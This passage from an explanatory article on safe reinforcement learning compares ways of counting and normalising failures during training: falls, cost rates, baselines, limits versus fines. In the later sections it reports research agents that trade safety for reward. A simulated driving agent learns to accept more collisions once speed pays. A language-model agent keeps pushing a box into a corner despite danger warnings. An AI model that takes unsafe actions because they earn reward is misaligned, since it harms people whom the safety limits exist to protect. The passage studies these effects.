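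| Falls while training the agent with SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction compared with PPO, agent's falls only | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
| Reduction if one agent is charged with all the controller's falls | 21.3 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction if 40 agents share the controller's falls | 200 times | 29 times | 18 times |

Counting falls from the recovery controller's training can also change which method looks safest. On Ant, constrained policy optimisation, which treats each fall as a cost and has no recovery controller, averaged 838 falls, about the same as SafeExplorer's 866. If SafeExplorer's total includes the controller's training, it rises to 18,589, about 22 times as many as constrained policy optimisation's, and the two methods no longer look equally safe. The comparison doesn't show that constrained policy optimisation was the better method, because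 it earned less than half of SafeExplorer's reward and never reached the threshold for success.

Whether to include the controller's falls depends on how often people reuse the controller and, as with any failures in training, on whether the falls happen in a simulator or on a physical robot. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that their method moves falls into a phase where they do little damage and happen under controlled conditions. But in their study, PPO's falls also happened in a simulator. Counting PPO's falls and ignoring the controller's requires assuming that only the second phase of training would be dangerous on real hardware.

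An override made from a person's decisions can have a different price. The Pong blocker learned from about 120 attempted catastrophes, all of which the person stopped, so its training caused no realised failures. It cost human time instead. Saunders and colleagues estimated this cost as

time = seconds per decision × decisions per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed

For Pong this is 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The time was this short only because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone, and a safer agent takes longer to supply the examples that a blocker needs. If the agent had made one attempt in every 100,000 decisions, as it did after learning to avoid the zone, the person would have had to watch for about 110 days.

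An agent that learns only from existing records has no new failures during training, but whoever made the records may have had some while collecting them. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, reported "zero unsafe states" during training for a car-racing agent. An ordinary learning agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe, before it drove well.

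They achieved the zero by keeping the agent out of the real environment, the original racing game. They built a world model, a simulator that a neural network learns from recordings. A person drove in this simulator for about five minutes, sometimes deliberately going onto the grass. The person then compared pairs of short clips and said which was better, giving safety as the reason where it applied. The system learned a reward from these answers and used it with the world model to plan its driving in the real game.

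The researchers built the world model from 600 games they had played in the real environment, or 800 for a harder version with potholes and other cars. They mostly drove safely but sometimes drove unsafely on purpose, because the simulator needs examples of what happens then. For a physical robot, they suggested collecting such examples under controlled conditions, by stopping a vehicle gently against foam barriers or having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. The reported count of zero excludes the unsafe driving in these recordings.

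It is reasonable not to count failures in existing recordings made for another purpose, because reusing them harms nobody. Kazantzidis and colleagues designed their method for this situation. But if a team has to make new recordings to train its agent, any failures in them should be counted. The team could reduce these failures by making fewer recordings, as long as the agent still had enough to learn from. When Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the number of games from 600 to 25, the agent that had learned from safety reasons drove only slightly worse. With 10 games, it could barely drive.

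Real failures also begin when the agent starts to drive in the real game. Agents trained without safety reasons often took turns too fast and ran onto the grass or spun out. Those trained with safety reasons slowed down and spent less time on the grass, but didn't avoid it completely. Because the agents practiced in a learned simulator, their first real failures came after training, so a count of training failures leaves them out.

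## Turning counts into rates and comparing them with a baseline

Researchers can compare the failure counts of two training runs only if both agents had the same opportunity to fail, called exposure. Dividing failures by exposure gives a failure rate. To judge whether a rate is high or low, researchers divide it by a baseline, usually a base model's rate or a limit that a designer has set. What they divide by can change which agent looks safer.

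### Failures per run, episode, step or completed task

Suppose two robots are learning to walk. An episode ends when the robot falls or when it completes the walk by reaching 1,000 steps. (A step is one action, not a stride.) Robot A falls at step 500 in every episode. Robot B falls at step 50 in four out of every five episodes and completes the other.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
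| Falls in 100 episodes | 100 | 80 |
| Falls in 120,000 steps | 240 | 400 |
| Falls per completed walk | No completed walks | 4 |

Robot B falls less often per episode but more often per step. The two rates rank the robots differently because a fall ends the episode. Each episode can contain at most one fall, so a fall at step 50 adds the same amount to the per-episode rate as a fall at step 500. Over a fixed number of steps, earlier falls leave room for more falls because the robot starts again sooner. In 120,000 steps, Robot A runs 240 episodes and Robot B runs 500.

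If Robot A is the base model, Robot B's failure ratio is 0.8 over equal numbers of episodes and 1.67 over equal numbers of steps. Reporting falls per run still requires choosing whether to match the length of runs by episodes or by steps.

The right unit depends on what the robot will do. To estimate how many repairs a robot will need during a week of training, an engineer needs falls per step. If the robot will deliver parcels, falls per completed delivery are more useful, since a robot that rarely falls is still useless if it never arrives.

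*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses the safe goal count, which is the number of training episodes in which the agent reaches its goal without breaking a constraint. An agent that stands still has no failures, but its safe goal count is zero. However, the count leaves out what happens in the other episodes. An agent with 100 safe crossings and 900 collisions has the same count as one with 100 safe crossings and 900 timeouts.

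For vehicles, distance is often a better measure of exposure than time. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated racing cars on a track with barriers. None of the cars completed the route, and lower cost per episode largely reflected less distance travelled, so Tetteh and Fleming did not treat the costs on this track as evidence of safety. If one car drives 50 metres and another drives 500, and both hit barriers equally often per metre, the first has a tenth as many collisions per episode.

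In most Atari games, including Ms. Pac-Man, deaths per game is a poor measure of how well an agent plays, because a complete game ends only when the player has lost every life. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), DQN and two of its successors ended each training episode when the agent lost its first life, but played whole games in testing. Deaths per episode is also a poor measure in that kind of training, because every episode that ends with a death contains exactly one.

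Deaths per million frames can fall as an agent improves, because a better player survives for longer. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) also warned that measuring in episodes can mislead because their length differs from game to game. The choice of unit also matters for Nikonova and colleagues' Crossroad results, but their main text doesn't state which unit they used. A collision ends the game in Crossroad, so counting collisions over equal numbers of episodes could give different ratios from counting them over equal numbers of frames, just as episodes and steps give different ratios for the two robots.

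### Safety Gym's three measures

In 2019, research groups were using different environments and procedures, which made their methods hard to compare. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym partly to fix this. It had 18 environments with safety constraints, each combining one of three robots (a simple point-like robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged walker) with one of three tasks (reaching a place, pressing a button or pushing a box) at one of two levels of danger. The hazards included fragile vases and moving objects, and their layout changed at random from one episode to the next. Safety Gym counted an unsafe step only once, even if the robot did several unsafe things during it.

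Ray and colleagues tracked three measures during training:

- the average return per episode
- the average cost per episode
- the cost rate, which is all cost so far divided by all steps so far

They described the choice of cost rate as "nonobvious and potentially controversial" and gave several reasons for it. A lower cost rate means that fewer unsafe things happened. Unlike total cost, it allows a comparison between runs of different lengths. It also has a simple relation to the cost limit, since the average training episode stays within the limit if

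cost rate × average episode length ≤ cost limit

The cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so the highest acceptable cost rate was 25 / 1,000 = 0.025. At that rate, the point and car robots would each have taken 250,000 unsafe steps in a training run of 10 million steps, and the four-legged robot would have taken 2.5 million in a run of 100 million.

Ray and colleagues rejected the alternative of counting only the cost above the limit, because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, whether above or below the limit. But they also defended cost limits by arguing that there is usually a point beyond which reducing cost further doesn't make a system meaningfully safer. If the limit marked that point, there would be no reason to count cost below it. For collisions, counting everything seems better, because a designer who tolerates 25 unsafe steps per episode would still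 prefer 5.

### Early harm and large swings

Ray and colleagues admitted two faults in the cost rate. One is that a long run can average away harm done early in training. If an agent has a cost rate of 0.1 for its first million steps and 0.01 from then on, its overall rate after two million steps is 0.055, more than twice the acceptable level. After ten million it is 0.019, which is within that level. The rate fell only because further training spread the 100,000 unsafe steps from the first million over a longer run.

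The other fault is that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one. The table shows three invented runs of four episodes each, with 1,000 steps per episode and a cost limit of 25.

| Run | Cost of each episode | Cost rate | Total cost above the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Swinging | 0, 50, 0, 50 | 0.025 | 50 |
| Cautious | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.005 | 0 |

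The steady run has the same cost rate as the swinging one and the same total above the limit as the cautious one, but reporting both measures distinguishes all three.

Several later papers add measures that would reveal the swinging run. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of training episodes that exceed the limit and the average excess in those episodes, which would be 50% and 25 for the swinging run. Tetteh and Fleming also report the share of test episodes whose cost is more than four times the limit, which distinguishes slight breaches from severe ones.

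*CSPO* (2026) measures how often the average cost of a training epoch (one round of collecting experience and updating the policy) exceeds the limit, and how many epochs the agent then takes to get back within it. The frequency excludes the first 30% of training. This is reasonable for judging whether a method becomes stable, but it leaves out the period when an agent with no prior knowledge is likely to do the most harm.

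Theorists face the same problem when they try to prove that an algorithm is safe while it learns. If C is the expected cost of the policy in a given episode and d is the cost limit, they can set a bound on either of two sums over all episodes:

with offsetting: sum of (C − d)

without offsetting: sum of max(0, C − d)

With offsetting, an episode below the limit makes up for one above it, even though driving carefully one day does not undo a collision on another. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls this "cancel safety" and notes that it is the weaker guarantee, because the sum without offsetting is always at least as large. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues wrote that they do not consider offsetting safe in practice.

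*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that some algorithms with a guarantee only for their average policy can be fully unsafe in half of the episodes. A bound on the total excess without offsetting rules this out in a long enough run. For example, if the total excess is at most 5,000, then at most 500 episodes can exceed the limit by 10 or more, however long the run is. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) adopted the sum without offsetting as their measure of safety during training, under the name "cost regret".

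### Safety Gym's comparison with PPO

A cost rate of 0.02 might be excellent in an environment full of obstacles and poor in an almost empty one. To average results over 18 environments, Ray and colleagues therefore divided each measure by the value that ordinary PPO reached at the end of training in the same environment. PPO received no information about cost, so it was the base model. With R for return per episode, C for cost per episode, ρ for cost rate and d for the cost limit, the formulas were

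normalised return = R / R of PPO

normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / max(ε, C of PPO − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ of PPO

PPO scores 1.0 on each measure, provided its own cost is above the limit. The normalised cost rate is a failure ratio in which each unsafe step counts as a failure. The normalised violation compares only the cost above the limit. For example, suppose the limit is 25 per episode, PPO has a cost of 125 and another method has a cost of 45. The other method exceeds the limit by 20 and PPO exceeds it by 100, so the other method's normalised violation is 0.2, although its cost is 36% of PPO's. The constant ε, set at 0.000001, prevents division by zero.

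The table gives averages over all 18 environments, with three seeds in each. TRPO is an older method related to PPO. The Lagrangian versions of both add a penalty for cost and keep raising it while the agent exceeds the cost limit. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) calculates a new penalty at every update.

| Method | Normalised cost rate | Normalised violation | Normalised return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
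| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.245 | 0.026 | 0.24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.265 | 0.018 | 0.331 |
| CPO | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.784 |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.004 | 1.132 | 1.094 |

PPO-Lagrangian's cost rate and return were both about a quarter of PPO's. The averages include the four-legged robot, which earned almost nothing with either Lagrangian method. CPO kept most of PPO's return but also more than half of the excess cost. This surprised Ray and colleagues, because CPO had done better than Lagrangian methods in earlier work. They blamed errors in its approximations and suspected that the earlier tests had been easier. They had tuned every method by hand and warned that the results might not show any of them at its best.

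They ranked every agent that broke the cost limit below every agent that met it. Between two agents that met the limit after equal amounts of training, one ranked higher if it had a higher return or a lower cost rate and was at least as good on the other measure. CPO broke the limit, so it ranks below both Lagrangian methods despite earning two to three times their return. The rule doesn't rank the two Lagrangian methods against each other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate.

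### Dividing by the cost limit

Another way to put cost on a common scale is to divide it by the cost limit, the most the designer is willing to accept. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to Safety Gym, dividing cost by the limit of 25 and reward by PPO's reward. A cost score of 1 means the agent is exactly at the limit, and 2 means it has twice the allowed cost.

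Dividing a method's result by the base model's shows whether the method helped, and dividing it by the limit shows whether the result is acceptable. A method can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Ji and colleagues tested FOCOPS, a method that restricts each policy update so that expected cost stays within the limit.

| | PPO's cost ÷ limit | FOCOPS's cost ÷ limit | FOCOPS's cost ÷ PPO's |
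| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-legged Ant robot, reaching goals | 1.81 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Four-legged Doggo robot, moving in a circle | 33.14 | 4.49 | 0.14 |

FOCOPS had 86% fewer unsafe steps than PPO on the circle task, but it still averaged about 112 per episode, four and a half times the limit. On the goal task it had only 63% fewer than PPO but was well within the limit.

A score relative to the limit depends on where the designer set that limit, and different papers use different limits for the same family of tasks. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents that learn only from recorded data. Their benchmark, DSRL, tests each method under three limits and averages the scores. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows this procedure with limits of 20, 40 and 80 for one group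 of tasks.

Averaging scores over several cost limits can hide a violation of one of them. A policy with a cost of 30 under limits of 20, 40 and 80 scores 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The average is 0.875, which counts as safe, even though the policy exceeded the strictest limit by half. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) instead uses a single limit of 10 for tasks from the same family. A policy with a cost of 15 would score 1.5 there and count as unsafe, but averaging over the three limits would give it a score of 0.44.

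Some designers want no unsafe steps, which sets the limit to zero, and a cost can't be divided by zero. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark set in a first-person video game, has a hard-constraint version with this limit. To handle such cases, Liu and colleagues added a small positive number ε to both the cost and the limit before dividing. With a limit of zero and a cost of 3, the score is 4 if ε is 1 and 3,001 if ε is 0.001. The plain count of 3 is more informative, because the score depends mostly on the choice of ε.

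Safety Gym's formula for violation has a similar weakness. If PPO, the base model, is already within the limit, the denominator becomes 0.000001, and a method that exceeds the limit by a single unsafe step scores one million. One such environment would dominate an average over 18 environments.

### Average overshoot in CRAX

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, describe a newer benchmark that runs on graphics processors and is fast enough to train each agent for 500 million steps. They compared PPO and seven safety methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, normally with ten seeds. The cost limit was again 25 per episode. For the easiest level, they also measured how far four of the methods went over the limit during training:

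average overshoot = average over training of max(0, C − d) / d

The average overshoot is the sum theorists use, except that costs below the limit don't offset costs above it, averaged over training and divided by the limit. Zero means the agent never exceeded the limit, and 0.5 means its excess averaged half the limit. With a limit of 25, an agent whose cost is 150 for a tenth of training and 20 for the rest has an average overshoot of 0.5, even though its final cost is within the limit.

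P3O looked best at the end of training but was the worst by this measure. It increases its penalty step by step while the agent is over the limit. It earned the highest reward among safe methods more often than any other method, in 8 of the 24 combinations of task and level. It also learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on the easiest versions of five of the eight tasks. But it had the largest overshoot of the four methods on all but one task. In Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated human has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit, P3O's excess averaged more than 25 per episode over all of training. Its final cost was 19.3, so a table of final results would not reveal these violations.

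The two Lagrangian methods ended with similar results but behaved differently during training. Ordinary PPO-Lagrangian keeps raising its penalty as long as the agent is over the limit, so the penalty tends to react late and then go too far. A variant called PPOPID also adjusts the penalty according to how large the excess is and how fast it is changing. It overshot the limit less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method exceeded it.

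FOCOPS never exceeded the limit in Humanoid Velocity, but it barely learned the task, with a reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. Episodes in this task end early if the humanoid falls, so it can't exceed the speed limit after a fall.

The same limit is also much stricter in some CRAX tasks than in others. Episodes last 200 steps in the task where a robot arm reaches for a target and up to 2,000 in Humanoid Velocity. Over a full-length episode, a limit of 25 therefore allows an average cost of 0.125 per step in the first task and 0.0125 in the second. Cost also measures different things in different tasks. Some tasks add a fixed amount for each unsafe step, while others add more the further the robot enters a danger area.

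A cut-off between safe and unsafe can make a tiny difference look large and hide a large one. When a small robot had to reach goals among hazards, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, and PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Tomilin and colleagues classed FOCOPS as unsafe and PPO-Lagrangian as safe. They also classed PPO as unsafe, with a cost of 100.4, four times that of FOCOPS.

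### Weak baselines

A failure ratio can be low because the tested method is safe or because the base model is bad. The DQN agent in Crossroad is an extreme example of a bad base model. It never learned to cross the road, so almost any competent agent would have a low ratio compared with it.

Safety Gym's results show a milder version of this effect. The harder environments had many more obstacles, and the unconstrained methods had much higher costs there. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised cost rate was 0.299 in the easier environments and 0.19 in the harder ones. Its cost limit was 25 in both, so the ratio probably fell mainly because PPO's cost rose. PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return also fell, from 0.354 to 0.126.

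A baseline's cost can also vary with the code that implements it. Ji and colleagues compared their own version of FOCOPS with the original on a task where a car has to press buttons. Their version's cost was 1.21 times the limit, and the original's was 6.02 times. A new method with a cost exactly at the limit would have a ratio of 0.83 against their version and 0.17 against the original. The original also earned far more reward, so it isn't obvious which version makes the fairer comparison.

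Changing the baseline can turn an improvement into a deterioration. In CRAX's goal-reaching task, PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 24.9 is a quarter of PPO's. Tomilin and colleagues also tested PPOCost, which subtracts cost from reward, and PPO-Lagrangian's cost is 2.4 times PPOCost's 10.2. PPO-Lagrangian also earned more reward (34.3 against 27.1), so its higher cost doesn't make PPOCost the better method. But a comparison with PPO alone would not show that a simple penalty reduces cost further.

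Even a large reduction from a fair baseline may leave the cost above the safety limit. In the easiest version of Humanoid Velocity, PPO had a cost of 1,153 per episode. PPOSauté, which lets the agent observe how much of its safety budget remains, reduced this to 480.5. That is a ratio of 0.42, but the cost was still 19 times the limit. When failures are rare, a high ratio may not mean that the new method is unsafe. If the base model has one failure and the new method has three, the ratio is 3, but both may be safe enough and the difference may be due to chance.

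### Averaging over several tasks

Researchers who test a method on several tasks usually want one overall figure. They can calculate a ratio for each task and average them, or add up the costs and divide one total by the other. The table does both for PPO-Lagrangian, using the final costs on CRAX's easiest level.

| Task | PPO's cost | PPO-Lagrangian's cost | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach goals among hazards | 100.4 | 24.9 | 0.25 |
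| Reach a target with an arm | 84.8 | 23.9 | 0.28 |
| Walk along a path with hazards | 15.0 | 16.6 | 1.11 |
| Move under a speed limit | 1,153.0 | 12.0 | 0.01 |
| Walk with some feet off the ground | 59.5 | 9.6 | 0.16 |
| Push a block | 227.7 | 17.6 | 0.08 |
| Move in a circle | 45.0 | 25.3 | 0.56 |
| Move under a low ceiling | 20.2 | 6.4 | 0.32 |
| All eight tasks | 1,705.6 | 136.3 | 0.08 from totals, 0.35 from averaging |

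PPO-Lagrangian's total cost across tasks was 92% lower than PPO's, but the reduction was 65% when the ratios for each task are averaged. The speed-limit task accounts for about two-thirds of PPO's total, so the first figure mostly describes that task. The second weights every task equally, including the path task, where PPO-Lagrangian had slightly more cost than PPO but both were well within the limit.

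Safety Gym's figures are averages of ratios, so PPO-Lagrangian's 0.245 doesn't mean it had 75.5% fewer unsafe steps in total. The four-legged robot trained for ten times as many steps as the others, so it would affect a total much more than it affects the average.

Averaging failure ratios across tasks can also make each of two methods look worse than the other. Suppose method X has half as many failures as method Y on one task and twice as many on another. With Y as the baseline, X's ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so X seems 25% worse than Y. With X as the baseline, Y's ratios are 2 and 0.5, so Y seems 25% worse than X. The geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product, is 1 in both directions, but it fails if any count is zero.

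Ji and colleagues divided each method's average reward score over ten tasks by its average cost score. Their version of PPO-Lagrangian ranked first with 0.64, although it exceeded the cost limit on three of the ten tasks. Its low costs on the other tasks offset the high ones. This is the same kind of offsetting that Müller and colleagues rejected between episodes.

The best way to average depends on how people will use the agents. Totals suit someone who plans to run all eight CRAX robots for equal numbers of episodes and considers a unit of cost equally serious in every task. Someone choosing a method for a ninth task would learn more from the individual ratios, which range from 0.01 to 1.11.

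## When a failure is also a loss of reward

In most games, dying is bad for the score. It ends the game or uses up a life, so an agent that learns only to score more will also learn to die less. Nikonova and colleagues chose five games that all reward safety in this way. If a new method halves the number of deaths in such a game, the agent may have become more careful or just better at the game.

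Suppose an agent with no safety measure crosses a road 10,000 times, and cars hit it 900 times, all in the first 2,000 crossings. A second agent has the same reward but learns twice as fast. It goes through the same stages of learning in half as many crossings, so cars hit it about 450 times. Its failure ratio is 0.5, although it has no safety measure either.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small grid environments for testing agents. They called a task a robustness problem if its reward matches what the designer wants, and noted that any agent has an incentive to solve such a problem. In one of these problems, a robot has to reach a goal on an island without entering the water, which breaks the robot and ends the episode. The robot can sense its distance from the water, and the designers want it to stay dry even while it is learning. Two standard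 learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, solved the task, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Neither could use the distance as a safety constraint, so they learned to stay dry from reward alone.

### Poor actions and unacceptable ones

A single reward puts poor actions, such as driving slowly, on the same scale as unacceptable ones, such as hitting a pedestrian. If a car loses 1 point for each minute of delay and 50 for hitting a pedestrian, arriving 50 minutes late has the same return as hitting a pedestrian and arriving on time.

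Recording collisions separately distinguishes the two drives, but it doesn't show how the agent treats collisions. One agent might reject every action that risks a collision, while another avoids collisions only because they reduce its reward. Both will have the same record as long as the penalty outweighs anything the agent could gain by taking the risk. To tell them apart, a researcher needs data from situations where the gain outweighs the penalty.

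### The price of a collision

Suppose a self-driving car earns 10 for each trip, pays a fine for each collision, and can drive slowly or fast.

| | Slow | Fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trips per hour | 6 | 8 |
| Collisions per hour | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hourly earnings with a fine of 50 | 55 | 65 |
| Hourly earnings with a fine of 150 | 45 | 35 |

With a fine of 50, driving fast brings in 20 more per hour from trips and costs 10 more in fines, so an agent that learns to maximise its earnings will speed. With a fine of 150, the extra fines come to 30, so the agent will drive slowly instead. Over 1,000 hours, the first agent has about 300 collisions and the second about 100. The failure ratio is 0.33, even though both agents have the same driving ability and learn in the same way.

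The agent stops speeding when the fine exceeds 100, which is the extra pay from speeding (20) divided by the extra collisions (0.2). If the pay per trip doubles, this threshold rises to 200, and the agent with a fine of 150 will learn to speed again. The collision count therefore depends on both the fine the designer sets and what else the agent can earn.

Designers often choose the penalty for a failure by hand, as *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes about research on autonomous driving. Some make the penalty larger for faster crashes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking the penalty by finding indifference points, where the reward function rates two options as equally good, and comparing the risk they imply with the risk people would accept. With a penalty of 50, for example, a car making six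 trips an hour receives more reward than a parked car until it has 1.2 collisions an hour, a rate hardly anyone would accept on the road. Most of the published driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues checked this way failed.

### A driving agent that learned to accept collisions

In a simulation by Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, an agent showed both effects in one training run. It learned by PPO to drive on a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles. Its reward at each step was

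reward = −1 (if it collides) + 0.4 × speed + 0.1 × lane

where speed runs from 0 at 20 metres per second to 1 at 30, and lane runs from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right. A collision also ends the episode, and this can cost far more than the penalty of 1. In the right-hand lane, the agent earns 0.1 per step at the lower speed and 0.5 at the higher one, so a crash 100 steps before the end would lose it another 10 to 50 points.

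In the first million steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37. By four million steps it was keeping right more often, and survival had reached 0.85. After that it learned to speed up. It had more collisions, but it gained more reward from speed than it lost from them.

The reward function stayed the same throughout. At first, crashes were the agent's largest loss, so it learned to avoid them. Once it could avoid most of them, it had more to gain from going faster than from avoiding the rest. Crash counts from only the first four million steps would have shown the agent becoming safer, with no sign of the later change.

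Rachum and colleagues also measured the agent's tendency to crash by picking six situations in which it had taken an action that led to a crash two steps later, and tracking the average probability of those actions during training. Unlike a count, this figure doesn't depend on how often the agent gets into danger. But they chose the six situations by hand, and warn that a policy's probabilities may mean little in situations it never reaches.

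### The case for keeping cost separate

Ray and colleagues had other reasons for limiting a separate cost, besides the difficulty of choosing a penalty. Even the right penalty makes only the best policy safe and doesn't ensure safety while the agent is learning. They also expected costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, because a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another.

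Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) also argue in *Position* that a stated limit on collisions makes a team more accountable than a fine does. Everyone can see that a team has relaxed the requirement if it raises the limit, whereas lowering the fine can pass for routine tuning. Outsiders can also check the collision count against a stated limit.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a separate cost lets an agent learn two estimates, one of future reward and one of future cost. When the cost is instead included in a single reward, the two are mixed before the agent learns anything.

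The usual reply is that a limit on cost can be turned back into a reward. Write R for the expected return, C for the expected cost, d for the cost limit, and λ for a multiplier that is never negative. The Lagrangian methods from Safety Gym look for a policy that maximises

R − λ(C − d)

and adjust λ until the cost is within the limit. For any fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent might as well receive a reward of r − λc at each step. The multiplier is simply a fine for each unit of cost.

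This reply is correct about what the agent learns from. An agent trained with a Lagrangian method still weighs collisions against reward and does not rule out any single collision. Its collision count depends on the chosen limit, much as the speeding car's count depends on the fine.

### When a fine and a limit lead to the same policy

Suppose the designer of the self-driving car sets a limit of 0.1 collisions per hour. The best policy within the limit is to always drive slowly, and any penalty above 100 leads to the same policy.

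If the limit is 0.2 collisions per hour, the best policy is to drive fast half the time, which gives 7 trips per hour and just meets the limit. A fine sets the reward lost per collision but not the number of collisions, so no fine makes this the single best policy. With a fine below 100, the agent earns most by always driving fast, and with a fine above 100, by always driving slowly. At exactly 100, it earns 50 an hour whatever mixture it chooses.

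The designer could instead penalize only the amount by which average collisions exceed 0.2 per hour. Any penalty above 100 per excess collision would then make the half-and-half policy best. But this is no longer a simple penalty for each collision, because whether a collision is penalized depends on the average.

The figure of 100 is the constraint's shadow price, the reward the agent has to give up for each collision it avoids. Ramirez and colleagues explain that if a problem is convex, a fine equal to the shadow price makes the constrained solution one of the best available. Convexity roughly means that each further reduction in cost requires giving up at least as much reward as the one before.

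If the problem is not convex, there may be no fine that works. In one of their examples, the task is to choose an angle x between 0° and 90° that makes cos(x) as small as possible while keeping sin(x) within a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30°. If a penalty of c × sin(x) replaces the limit, the best angle is 90° when c is below 1, which gives twice the permitted sine, and 0° when c is above 1, which is stricter than necessary. At c = 1 the two angles tie, and 30° is still worse than both. The car could alternate between two speeds, but here the solution has to be a single angle.

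### Different failures on the way to the same policy

Two methods with the same best policy can produce very different numbers of failures during training. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents to control the heating and cooling of simulated buildings. The agents had to reduce energy use and carbon emissions while keeping every room within a comfortable range. An uncomfortable room is a much milder failure than a collision, but both involve the same choice between penalizing failures in the reward and setting a limit on them.

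The first agent had a fixed penalty for discomfort, and the second had a Lagrangian penalty. The third had an override that used a model of the building to replace each action with the nearest one predicted to keep the rooms comfortable. The fixed penalty was about four times the shadow price, so in theory the best policy under it was also the best policy that kept the rooms comfortable. The table gives discomfort per step, in thousandths, in tests during training.

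| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian penalty | Override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 0.14 |
| 400,000 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.10 |
| 3 million | 21.2 | 1.6 | 0.13 |

The agent with the fixed penalty never reliably learned to keep the rooms comfortable. Chen and colleagues suspect that its learning signal was too weak, because all the rooms shared one reward, so discomfort in any one room changed it little. The Lagrangian penalty grew until that discomfort had a noticeable effect on the reward. The override kept discomfort low from the start, but that agent's energy use and emissions later got worse. The Lagrangian agent had the best overall score. Each method had only two or three runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

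A penalty can also stop working when the surroundings change. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues tested several penalties for discomfort with a planner instead of a learning agent. The penalty that scored best in the original buildings did 3.9% worse than a strict constraint in 48 new ones, because the shadow price differs from building to building. A smaller penalty that was 7.5% worse than the constraint in the original buildings was 379% worse in the new ones.

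Lagrangian methods don't prevent failures during training either, because their penalty tends to react late, as in the CRAX experiments. The penalty can stay at zero until the average cost has exceeded the limit, according to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the self-driving car's reward doubled, its old multiplier would be too low, and the car would speed until training raised the multiplier enough.

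A limit is also not always the better choice. Chen and colleagues calculated that if people valued comfort at less than it costs to provide, a suitable penalty would beat the strict constraint by up to 28%. Ramirez and colleagues restrict their argument to non-negotiable requirements. Avoiding pedestrians fits that description better than keeping a room from getting slightly too cold.

### Tasks in which the unsafe action pays

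Researchers can separate safety from skill by testing agents on tasks where an unsafe action earns more reward. Ray and colleagues trained agents without any cost signal for unsafe behavior, partly to confirm that an agent could do Safety Gym's tasks well and still be unsafe.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) compared both kinds of task using gridworlds based on those of Leike and colleagues. The agents were language models that planned each episode in advance and, after every three episodes, wrote rules for themselves to use in the next round. Some learned from their reward alone, while others also received an unexplained warning after each unsafe step.

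In the Whisky and Gold task, an item on the way to the goal gives 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later actions random. An agent that takes it usually ends up with about 1 point, compared with 44 for walking around it. In the Side Effects task, a box blocks the direct route. Pushing it into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, earns 45 points, while a detour that leaves the box movable earns 43. The table shows the number of warnings Claude Sonnet 4.6 triggered in its last three episodes, as the median of three runs. Only the agents in the last column could see the warnings.

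| Task | Fixed instructions, no learning | Learning from reward alone | Learning from reward and warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisky and Gold (unsafe action loses reward) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Side Effects (unsafe action gains reward) | 2 | 3 | 0 |

In Whisky and Gold, learning from reward alone removed every failure, so the failure count couldn't show which agent had been told about danger, though it could in Side Effects. Gemini 3 Flash had the same results, except that it triggered 3 warnings in Side Effects without learning. The warnings didn't always work, since Claude was still pushing the box into the corner at the end of one of the three runs.

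### Changing what the risk is worth

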